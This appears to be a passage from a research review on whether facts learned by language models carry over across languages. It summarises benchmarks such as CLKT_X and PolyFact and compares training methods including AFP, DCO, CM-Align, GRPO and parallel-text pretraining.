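Models also learn facts after pretraining, when they already know several languages. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (Lasik, Dušek and Lango, 2026) introduces a test, CLKT_X, to measure whether such facts carry over to other languages. The test contains 400 invented people with Polish names, each with a year of birth, a year of death and a city of residence.

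The researchers trained each model on questions and answers about all 400 people in a source language, usually English, and about half of them in the target language as well. Training stopped when the model answered 90% of the validation questions correctly. They then tested the model in the target language on the people its training had covered only in the source language. Lasik and colleagues call the accuracy on these questions knowledge conductivity.

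Llama 3 8B scored 46.8% in French, 46.1% in Italian, 27.9% in Polish, 26.6% in Chinese and 14.9% in Japanese. These questions are easier than many real ones, because the data keep the Polish names and many of the answers are years. The best model still missed more than half of them, so recognising the name can't be the only difficulty. Blum and colleagues' small models could transfer every fact when 30% of the facts appeared in both languages, a smaller share than the 50% here.

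Larger models did not reliably do better. In Polish, Llama 1B scored 37.1%, well above the 8B model. Larger models may reach 90% accuracy after fewer examples, which would give them less time to connect the two languages, but Lasik and colleagues didn't test this.

Extra pretraining on the target language raised the 8B model's score to 42.4% in Polish and 18.8% in Japanese, and left it almost unchanged in Chinese. In Japanese, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 46.5% for cities but fell from 8.8% to 5.0% for years. There are only 20 cities, and many people share each one, so the model may have become better at producing city names in Japanese sentences without linking people to facts any more reliably.

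Lasik and colleagues also tested AFP (Align after Pretraining), which trains a model to form similar internal states for a text and its translation, and to follow instructions in both languages. The table shows conductivity, in percent, with and without this training.

| Model | Languages | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | English to Polish | 27.5 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3B | English to Chinese | 18.3 | 31.4 |
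| Bielik 4.5B | Polish to Czech | 15.4 | 37.5 |
| Llama 1B | English to Polish | 37.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama 1B | English to Chinese | 24.9 | 19.9 |

The two larger models improved a lot without ever seeing the test facts in the target language, so the gains must come from better access to facts learned in the source language rather than from new copies. The alignment data did not contain the invented people, so the method seems to change how widely a model can use a new fact. Tests on invented people can't show whether it also makes facts learned during pretraining available in other languages.

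The scores for real people in the same benchmark are harder to use because the reported consistency doesn't match the accuracy figures. Llama 1B answered 21.0% of these questions correctly in English and 7.1% in Japanese. Under the paper's definition of consistency, at most about a third of the facts it got right in English could also be right in Japanese, but the paper reports 75.3%.

### Rewarding the same answer in every language

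Von Rad and colleagues worked with facts that models may already know. Their PolyFact dataset has 58,807 facts from Wikidata, each as a multiple-choice question in 12 languages. They used it to compare four kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the right answer in each language separately.
- DCO makes the probabilities of the possible answers more alike across languages.
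- CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as a guide for the other languages.
- Their version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question eight times in all 12 languages. It gives one point for each correct answer, takes away half a point for an answer that isn't among the options, and adds a point if all 12 answers are right.

The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points. The multiple-choice results are for nine widely used languages in PolyFact, and the open-answer results are for seven languages in KLAR.

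| Training | OLMo 2 7B, multiple choice | OLMo 2 7B, open answers | Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | Qwen 2.5 7B, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before (%) | 46.7 | 24.6 | 54.2 | 47.7 |
| Fine-tuning | +4.1 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +6.3 | +5.2 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +11.8 | +2.9 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | +8.4 | +5.2 | +9.4 |

Fine-tuning did best on multiple-choice questions but added little when the model had to produce the answer. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that it mostly taught the format. On OLMo, it also barely changed the consistency between languages. DCO improved consistency most, by 5.9 RankC points in both models, but this didn't help Qwen with open questions. A model can evidently learn to rank a given list of answers in the same order across languages without getting better at finding the answer.

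CM-Align worked best for open answers in OLMo, whose English is far stronger than its other languages, and GRPO worked best in Qwen. GRPO also improved open answers in ten languages not included in the training, by 5.9 points in OLMo and 8.2 in Qwen.

The researchers removed KLAR facts that overlapped with the training data, so these gains are unlikely to come from the model learning new copies of the facts. Some of the gains probably reflect better access to facts it had already learned. But OLMo's English accuracy also rose by about a sixth with GRPO, so part of the improvement may come from the model getting better at answering this kind of question in any language. That is useful, but it doesn't give the model access to facts it previously couldn't recall in a particular language.

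After GRPO, OLMo had 38% more neurons that responded mainly to English and 31% fewer that responded mainly to Swahili. Von Rad and colleagues link this to greater sharing between languages. If they are right, the sharing comes from the model relying more on English, but they didn't test whether changing these neurons affects recall.

### Why parallel text helps translation more than recall

Training on text that appears with its translation seems an obvious way to connect languages, and it clearly improves translation. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.35 billion parameters on English and one other European language, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that contain both languages. Removing these documents lowered the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human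 translations, from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents with translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2.

Other abilities barely depended on these documents. Without them, accuracy fell by about 10% when models answered a question in one language about a passage in another, which doesn't test recall because the passage contained the answer. Accuracy fell by at most 4% in tests of understanding and reasoning.

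Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, found a similar difference on a larger scale. They placed each document next to its translation for the first 100 billion tokens of training, then presented documents separately for another 20 billion. Compared with ordinary training on the same documents, this raised the BLEU score for English and French from 19.3 to 34.0, but average accuracy on language-understanding tasks rose only from 47.7% to 47.8%. For English and Swahili, BLEU rose from 9.1 to 13.2 and accuracy from 49.4% to 50.1%. The tasks included some science questions but did not directly test factual recall.

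Von Rad and colleagues did test recall. Before any of the four kinds of training, they trained copies of both models on 235.5 million tokens of TED talks with their translations. Accuracy on open KLAR questions fell by 7.5 points in OLMo and 8.8 in Qwen. In languages outside the training, it fell by 5.0 and 12.0 points. They attribute this to a disruption in how the models write answers, not to a loss of knowledge. That explanation fits OLMo better than Qwen, because OLMo's multiple-choice accuracy stayed almost the same while Qwen's fell by 5.2 points.

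A likely reason for the difference between translation and recall is that a model can get the content it needs from a translation in the same document. To predict the French version of a talk, it can read the English version a few lines earlier instead of retrieving the content from its weights. Huang and colleagues found that training on paired documents made models better at using a translation in the prompt, but a factual question doesn't include one.

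Other ways of mixing languages have also done little for recall. In one experiment, Gaber and colleagues replaced words in their English and Arabic training text with translations. In another, they trained the model to give matching passages similar internal states. An appearance of a fact in the other language was still worth only 2.2% as much as one in the same language in the first experiment, and 2.5% in the second. AFP, which also brings the internal states for translations closer together, worked much better in Llama 3B. But Llama 3B had already learned both languages, and the CLKT_X names were spelled the same in each, whereas Gaber and colleagues' small model had to connect two separate vocabularies from the start.

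The results of Blum and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their models transferred more facts when more of the training data appeared in both languages. But that shared data consisted of the same kind of facts as the test, about people and cities with the same names in both languages. TED talks contain few statements about where someone was born or who manufactures a product. Parallel text may therefore help recall only if it contains many such facts. Adding it would also give the model new copies of those facts, so to measure whether the model had become better at recalling facts across languages, researchers would have to test it on other facts that appear in only one language.
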